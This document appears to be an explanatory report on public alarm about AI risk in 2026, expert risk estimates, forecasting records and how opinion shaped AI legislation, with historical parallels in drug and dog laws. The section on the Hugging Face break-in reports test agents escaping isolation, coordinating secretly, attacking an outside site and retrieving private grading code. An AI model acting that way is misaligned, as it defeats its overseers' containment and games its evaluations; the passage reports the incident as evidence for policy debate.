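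### No agreed probability

Judging whether the public worries too much requires knowing how large the danger is, and experts disagree about that. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Among the 1,321 who answered its most direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists two much higher estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies, though he is skeptical of such claims.

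| Who gave the estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% median, 16.2% mean | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date |
| Harvard audience after the event, 2026 | 70% median | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
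| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so someone who expects a slowdown could accept that figure and still think extinction unlikely.

Even a single survey can support different conclusions. If nine experts put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks, but the mean may be a better guide to policy if the tenth expert could be right, because it reflects how high her estimate is.

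The wording of the question matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions adopted the viewpoint of people who expect doom. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered four versions of the question and that the median was about 5% on three and 10% on the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but all four versions asked about something like extinction.

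Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the same survey. Researchers' median date for AI that could do most human jobs was at least 69 years earlier than for the full automation of labor, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two questions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to justify such a gap.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers cannot settle the disagreement among humans, because the models are trained on human writing, including articles about these surveys.

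No one can show that the public's worry is too high or too low by comparing it with a correct figure. It is easier to check whether people worry more when new evidence of danger appears.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

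This was important evidence for anyone worried about loss of control, because large numbers of agents got past barriers that their developer had built. Yet the public hardly reacted at first. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who put AI among the government's top priorities jumped only in September and October, after Coxon and others gave their warnings.

Some people became frightened before September. Sharp recalled that after he discussed what he called a "viral, sci-fi rendition" of the hack, a listener criticized him for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified of AI. But the break-in injured no one and happened during a test that few people understood, so it was hard to picture. Most of the public seems to have paid attention only when someone explained the danger in simple terms and resigned over it.

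The break-in may still have influenced the public indirectly, by helping to persuade AI researchers to speak out. If so, public concern followed a real event about two months late. A government that waited for voters to become alarmed would have lost those two months, even though METR's findings were available in August.

Over a longer period, general anxiety about AI has tracked its progress poorly. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, although AI became far more capable in between. The survey question may be too crude to detect a change, because someone slightly concerned in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

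People can also become alarmed when the feared event has not happened. On November 30, 2026, a rumor spread that unreleased Anthropic research had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking. *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that social media users told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents, and that by that night the rumor was clearly wrong. Parekh describes an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued that AI companies profit from such panics. Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation on the morning of the rumor, and the company's stock jumped. Parekh leans against Tufekci's argument.

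The rumor had some basis. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. People had been right that AI was becoming dangerous to encryption, but badly wrong about how soon they needed to store water.

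### Who has the better record?

When people don't know how large a danger is, they can still check whose earlier predictions came true. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) writes that he used to think young researchers who studied rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now argues that the public should listen to them, because they have been right for ten years about how quickly AI would improve, while the people who dismissed it have been wrong.

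Bregman's example of a failed skeptic is the commentator Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found that all but one were wrong. In 2025, for instance, Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini unrealistic, but a year later Gemini had 750 million. Bregman contrasts him with Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots and that AI agents would carry out tasks on the web.

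Kokotajlo was also lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman writes that the world is running five months ahead of it. That estimate comes from the organization that produced the scenario, so it is not independent. But METR separately estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

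Choosing one person from each side is a poor way to compare two groups. If 100 people each made five predictions by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right. Kokotajlo probably wasn't just lucky, because his predictions were much more specific than yes-or-no guesses. But Zitron's failures are weak evidence against skeptics who accepted that AI would improve and doubted only that it would escape control. Gary Marcus, for example, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, criticized the scenario for asserting without argument that AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution.

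A fairer comparison would score everyone's forecasts by the same rule. The usual one is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The forecast of 81% therefore scores 0.04 and the forecast of 30% scores 0.49. One event proves little, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, but over dozens of questions the scores would show who understood AI better.

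In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews also admits that he was too skeptical in 2015. He had distrusted predictions that relied on abstract reasoning and extending trends far into the future, but he concedes that this method worked "shockingly well in this case". He also mentions that the same method failed when the Extropians, an earlier group of technology enthusiasts, used it.

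Skeptics point to past predictions of disaster that failed. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Humanity survived, but Russell's warning may not have been foolish, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look mistaken afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war in 1962, and fear of another crisis helped persuade them to set up a hotline.

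In *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, Capelouto (2026) found parallels between the AI debate and old newspaper debates about nuclear power, though he says the comparison has limits. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that expectations of a technological apocalypse spread in similar ways each time, but accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction must be judged separately.

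Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, claims that catastrophic predictions about technology consistently overestimate the harm. Yet most of his examples show people underestimating a technology. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, and Steve Ballmer thought the iPhone would never win a significant share of the market. These mistakes support Bregman's claim that people keep underestimating AI. The 1960s fear that automation would cause mass unemployment, which Miron also cites, supports his claim better.

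The main weakness in Bregman's argument is that he credits these forecasters with being right about what AI would be able to do, and a catastrophe would require more than that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI soon becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, a 20% chance that such a system would escape control, and a 10% chance that nobody could then stop it. The overall risk is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

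If the forecasters' record persuades someone to raise the chance of very powerful AI from 50% to 90%, their estimate of the risk rises to 1.8%. It cannot go above 2% unless one of the other numbers changes. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to raise the chance of escape, and it fits earlier warnings that AI systems would break rules to reach their goals. But OpenAI's agents did not prevent people from stopping them, so the incident is weaker evidence about the last number.

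A 2022 forecasting tournament tested more directly whether people who predict AI well also see a high risk of extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. Yet when the organizers checked the questions resolved by 2025, they found little relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

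## Whether public alarm makes governments act

Public worry about AI, even when well founded, protects people only if someone in power acts on it. Most Americans wanted more AI regulation long before September 2026, but in December the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how often governments do what the public wants and studying what stops them.

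### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 significant changes in American opinion on policy questions between 1935 and 1979. A year after each change, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. So when policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy and opinion matched more often on salient issues and after large changes in opinion.

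The September alarm hardly changed what Americans wanted. The share who favored more AI regulation had risen only six points since December 2025, while the share who called AI a priority had tripled. If governments are more likely to do what the public wants when people consider an issue important, the alarm should have made a law more likely. But legislators learned little new from it about which rules people preferred.

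Policy can take years to catch up with public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public favored a change, the US government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page also estimated how well the wishes of people with average incomes, affluent people, and organized interest groups each predicted the outcome when the wishes of the other two groups stayed the same. By this measure, affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence, but people with average incomes had almost none.

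Critics found that conclusion too strong. Omar Bashir (2015) ran the same method on simulated data and showed that it tends to underestimate the influence of people with average incomes. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) pointed out that the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. This doesn't prove that average citizens have power, because when both groups want the same thing, the data cannot show whose wishes counted.

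Affluent Americans and others both want AI safety, though the affluent want it somewhat less strongly. If Gilens and Page are right, the AI industry is a more likely obstacle to government action than rich voters are. The industry spends heavily on politics, although its leaders disagreed in 2026 about how much regulation they wanted.

### The public as a thermostat

Public demand can also fall once a government acts. Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on government spending. People in a cold room ask for more heat and stop asking when the room is warm enough. In a simple version of his model,

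*R* = *W* − *P*

where *W* is how much of a policy people want, *P* is how much they have, and *R* is how much more they ask for. Wlezien found that after the US government increased defense spending, fewer Americans wanted it to spend still more.

Suppose people want AI regulation at level 6 on a ten-point scale and currently have level 2, so the gap, *R*, is 4. A law that raises regulation to level 4 cuts *R* to 2. But if more powerful models then lead people to want level 8, *R* goes back to 4, and a pollster measuring *R* will see no change from before the law.

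Demand for AI regulation did not fall after California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier AI. People may have wanted more regulation as the technology advanced, or they may not have noticed the laws, which mainly require companies to disclose information. Government action reduces demand for more regulation only if people can tell what the government has done. A government might therefore satisfy the public with a conspicuous measure that does little about the danger, or get no credit for a useful measure because people don't notice it.

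### Attention and policy windows

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to most problems follows a cycle. Specialists worry about a problem before anyone else notices. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People gradually learn how much the solution would cost, lose interest and turn to something else. Downs added that the agencies and programs created during the excitement usually outlast it.

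American politics went through something like this cycle over AI in 2023. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer promised bipartisan legislation and held a series of closed-door forums for senators, but no comprehensive law followed. President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. The AI Safety Institute set up under Biden survived under a new name, which fits Downs's view that institutions created while public attention is high tend to outlast it.

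John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why attention to a problem often doesn't lead to government action. He described three streams that usually run independently. Officials become aware of problems through events and statistics, specialists develop proposals, and elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A law becomes possible when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates need to have a bill ready before one opens.

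### The September 2026 alarm

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on the stage of training in which models learn from huge amounts of text. Published counts of the post's views range from Zeteo's 24 million to the 104 million reported by Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

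According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Over the next few days, other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar warnings. On September 12, Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman agreed.

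Both chambers of Congress returned to Washington that week for a short session before the election campaign. Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that no one expected them to act on AI. But members of both chambers had already introduced dozens of AI bills they could vote on, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

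The warnings revived several of these bills. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would create a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their systems so that a person could shut them down. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, pushed a broader bill called the Frontier Act. Solender reported that Lieu also privately proposed to Democratic leaders a bipartisan select committee on AI.

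The opposition came from Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House calendar, and President Trump, who held the veto. Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should not "smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. Trump called the danger a hoax the next day. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but warned that the process might not be quick.

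Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 to pass his own kill-switch bill, which would leave the switch under the companies' control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection can stop it. Kennedy considered any other AI law "impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the weeks after them too, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

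News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by September 28, the only AI measure with a realistic chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Congress went home without passing an AI safety law.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several finished proposals but lacked the political conditions to pass one. Bringing a bill to a vote would usually have required 60 senators in the Senate, and Johnson's agreement in the House. Public alarm prompted individual legislators to act within a week, but not the leaders who could have scheduled a vote.

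It is also doubtful that the legislators who did act were responding to the public. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked websites. Few polls had yet measured how voters felt about Coxon's warning. The senators may have been responding directly to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to AI researchers' warnings, and public attention may have given them a better chance of being heard.

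Solender compares the episode to the crises that preceded major bipartisan laws in 2021 and 2022. One of those laws, the first major gun safety law in decades, passed about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. That crisis had identifiable victims and a president, Joe Biden, who wanted to sign a bill, whereas in September 2026 the public had heard frightening forecasts from experts, which the president rejected.

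### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. The same day, voters decided 41 local contests on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40. They lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

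Polls about the congressional elections seem to contradict one another. Brent Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that AI drove 1% of votes. An NBC News poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor.

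Voters in the 2026 midterms had concerns other than AI. In the AP Voter Poll, an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About four in ten also said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump (WGAU, *How America voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

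| Poll | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI | Mills |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Most important issue facing the country | About 40% economy, 30% state of democracy | PBS News |
| Exit poll, November | How much did AI data centers matter to your vote? | More than half called them at least a major factor | CBS News |

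All of these results may be accurate, since voters could name several major factors. Together they suggest that AI was a common secondary concern.

A small group of voters can still decide a close race. If 1% of voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the margin would move by 2 points. That could decide a House seat, but it would not explain a national victory. The effect would be smaller if some of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

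### What the results meant

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had helped the Democrats. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers had helped them win and that groups favoring faster AI had struggled to turn money into victories. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) agreed. Curi's *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (2026) reported that Democrats had used AI policy to defeat Republicans in swing districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

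Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to test this idea with numbers. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were boosters. Two of the five defeated Republican senators were also boosters. The meaning of the House figure depends on how many House Republicans were boosters. If 180 of 220 were, then about 7% of the boosters lost, compared with 5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. A fairer test would compare boosters and skeptics who ran in equally competitive districts.

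However, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to raise the issue. Neither comparison separates the effect of AI from the effect of running in a particular district.

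An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But an advantage on an issue doesn't necessarily win votes. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

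*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and ballot questions, and from the effect of the results on policy. Some of these articles treat these as a single question. An issue can feature in many advertisements without deciding many votes. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, and this spending shows that strategists expected the issue to sway voters.

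Politicians' beliefs about what happened in the election may matter most for policy. A senator who wrongly thinks her colleagues lost their seats because of AI will act much like one who has good evidence for it. Alex Bores told Curi that the election was AI's "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics, although the polls do not support this. Senator John Hickenlooper made AI safety one of his party's three priorities within three weeks of the vote.

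*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways elections make governments responsive. Voters can replace politicians, or politicians can change their positions because they expect to lose otherwise. Both seem to have happened in 2026. The new Congress will include more supporters of AI safety, such as Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost anyway, and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, the campaign adviser who pointed out these changes, admitted he had not seen the governors' private polls.

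### Data centers instead of frontier AI?

People can vote against a large, visible data center near their homes, but no local ballot measure lets them vote on the risk of an AI system that nobody can control. They may therefore have directed some of their anxiety about AI at data centers and electricity bills, leaving politicians under less pressure to regulate frontier models.

Many voters, though, were worried about the data centers themselves. According to Reason, their main concern was that data centers would raise electricity prices. People can oppose a project over higher bills without having any view about superintelligence. They also objected to the use of water and to tax breaks for developers.

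Persily called these objections reasonable but thought broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the facilities. Buchanan heard something similar in focus groups. People described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used to spy on them. When he explained that data centers run services such as GPS and Netflix, people replied that those already worked well enough. These complaints are about who benefits from AI as well as about water and power.

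Measures against data centers could still slow frontier AI, because companies need computing power to develop it. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the Texas governorship, promised a moratorium on data center construction until the state passes new rules. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with tough positions on data centers also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans. Texas accounts for 41% of the computing capacity that the United States is due to add in 2028, and restrictions there and in other states could delay nearly two-thirds of that year's total, according to Curi. By delaying this capacity, the backlash might slow development more than any of the state laws on frontier AI.

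A moratorium on data centers would be a poorly targeted way to slow dangerous AI, however. Hinojosa's moratorium is meant to last until Texas has rules on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company could follow all of those rules and still train a dangerous model in its new data center. Delays would affect computers used for medical research as much as those used for risky experiments, and some companies would build abroad instead. Most data centers due to open in 2027 are already under construction, so any slowdown would come late if the worst risks arrive soon.

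Events in Congress give some support to the idea that data centers displaced frontier AI as a concern. Weeks after researchers warned of extinction, the measure closest to passing was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to keep consumers and small businesses from paying for the power-grid upgrades that data centers require. Even that bill failed, and its sponsor, the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, lost his seat.

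But the election campaign also covered AI issues beyond data centers. In swing districts, Democratic groups attacked Republicans over a 2025 vote to block state AI laws. According to Giella, Chris Van Hollen's plan for the Senate covers the cost of data centers, independent evaluations of leading AI companies, and legal liability for the harm their products cause. Anger about electricity seems to have drawn attention to AI that could extend to other AI issues. A survey could test this by comparing how much people care about federal safety rules in towns that have restricted data centers and in similar towns that have not. If people care less in the towns with restrictions, the public in Wlezien's thermostat model would be responding to the wrong policy.

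### Where governments did act

Opponents of the AI industry won their clearest victory in Congress more than a year before the public alarm. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On July 1, after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed, senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

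There is reasonable evidence that public opinion contributed to the Senate's removal of the ban. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, found voters against the ban by about three to one. But organized groups also pressed the Senate. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers, and child-safety campaigners and musicians wanted to keep particular state laws. The margin of the Senate vote exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose.

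The Senate was also voting to keep things as they were. American lawmaking gives a determined minority many chances to stop a bill, which usually hurts people who want new rules but helped them in July 2025. The public may find it much easier to stop Congress from weakening AI regulation than to get it to pass any.

Congress can act quickly on a narrower harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2. Teenage victims had told their stories to legislators, the first lady campaigned for the bill, and large technology companies supported it. The case fits Kingdon's theory well, because the problem, the proposal and the politics were all in place at the same time. It also shows that a law is much easier to pass when the victims are visible and nobody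 powerful objects.

The three state laws on frontier AI, which mainly require disclosure, match majority opinion. The September alarm did not cause them, because governors had signed all three by July 2026. California's history suggests that public support was not enough either. In 2024, polls commissioned by supporters of a stricter bill showed that most Californians favored it, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and legislators used their report to write the milder law that he signed the next year. Anthropic endorsed that law. Public opinion was much the same both times, but experts and parts of the industry had moved closer to the legislature's position.

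In all three states, Democrats also held the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature. Majorities of Republicans want more AI regulation too, so if public opinion were enough, some Republican-controlled states should have passed similar laws. Party control probably helps explain why opinion led to action in some states and not in others.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for humans to keep control of AI, less than three months after the September alarm. British surveys had shown strong support for regulation since at least early 2025, so he had little reason to fear a backlash. But public opinion may not have prompted the speech. The attack on the benefits system and a parliamentary committee's request for a bill may also have influenced him. So far he has only made a promise, which does not bind any company.

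Public support also did not lead to fast action in the European Union. More than eight in ten Europeans wanted careful management of AI at work, yet the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Companies and governments had complained that the rules were not ready, and no comparable public campaign defended the original deadline.

### Congress in December

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches remained in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had declared AI a national emergency, though without legal force, and called for a pause in developing the most advanced models.

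The Democrats were instead making plans for January. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that they were debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Hickenlooper, who complained in his letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly", proposed a Senate committee on AI. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers and promised to move bipartisan bills at the same time. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the party had turned its attention to AI's most serious dangers.

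A new committee could give senators the expertise to write better laws. It could also let them appear to be acting while public attention fades, which is roughly what happened after Schumer's forums in 2023. So Van Hollen's promise to work on bills in the meantime matters at least as much as the committee.

Investors seem to have expected the election to matter. Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after it, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Investors risk their own money on such judgments, but the fall does not show which policies they feared. For example, limits on construction in Texas would hurt these companies even if Congress never passed a safety law.

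The votes in Congress will still be hard to find. Even with 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need 4 Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a veto by Trump. Hawley and Kennedy have already sponsored AI bills, so a modest testing requirement might get 4 Republican votes. Finding 11 Republicans who would defy the president will be much harder, unless he changes his mind or Democrats attach the rules to a bill he wants to sign.

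## Whether laws passed in alarm turn out worse

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, the September alarm will still be fresh. Critics of governing by fear expect such laws to turn out badly because legislators hurry, few dare to object, and the rules stay in force after people have calmed down. Some well-known laws fit this description, but others passed just as quickly have protected people for decades.

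### Two American drug laws

In the fall of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavored medicine for infections. Many were children with sore throats. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but the law did not require a safety test. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it.

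About eight months later, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A bill to replace the 1906 law had already languished in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Legislators added the section on new drugs, which would have prevented the disaster, only after the deaths.

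Something similar happened with a drug bill in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements were misleading them, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts. His bill was losing momentum by July 1962, when he alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries had given to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Both chambers passed a revised bill unanimously on October 2.

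The alarm changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Kefauver's price controls were dropped and the agency's staff drafted new safety provisions. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, and a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

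Critics say that most of this had little to do with thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had already kept the drug off the American market by using the 1938 law to demand better safety data. Thalidomide was also an effective sedative, so a rule requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has caused deaths ever since by holding back good drugs. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects to their reliance on animal tests, since thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice.

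The critics overlook the law's new controls on drug trials, which applied directly to what had gone wrong with thalidomide. While the FDA was considering the drug, the company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as part of a loosely supervised trial, and 17 American babies were born with deformities.

The harm from lost drugs is harder to estimate. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in the 1970s that patients lost far more from missing innovation than they gained from being protected against bad drugs. But approvals had started to fall before the law took effect, and they also fell in other countries. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the older rules, it found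 no good evidence that roughly 1,050 of them worked.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, supports Peltzman with newer evidence, including the enormous benefits of approving Covid vaccines faster in 2020. The vaccine case is a strong argument for reviewing drugs quickly in an emergency, but a weaker one against the 1962 law, because the vaccine makers had first run large controlled trials of the kind the law requires.

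The alarm over thalidomide also delayed the regulation of medical devices. Congress had been planning to regulate them in the early 1960s, but it turned its attention to drugs and did not regulate devices until 1976, according to MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023). In the meantime, a poorly designed contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured thousands of women.

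### Dangerous dogs

On May 8, 1991, two pit bull terriers attacked a British man named Frank Tempest and badly injured his face. Ten days later another pit bull mauled a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan. On May 22 the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised Parliament a ban on dogs bred for fighting (Hansard, 1991). The House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Bill in a single day in June, and it became law on July 25, eleven weeks after the attack on Tempest.

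The Act banned people from breeding, selling or giving away pit bulls and other fighting types. Existing owners could keep their dogs only under strict conditions, such as muzzling them in public. The Act also made it a crime to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control in a public place.

The government had consulted the public the year before on measures for all dogs, including a tougher offense for owners who failed to control them. But it improvised the breed ban. Baker told Parliament that the Kennel Club, vets and an animal welfare charity all wanted pit bulls gone, though he had met them only the day before his announcement.

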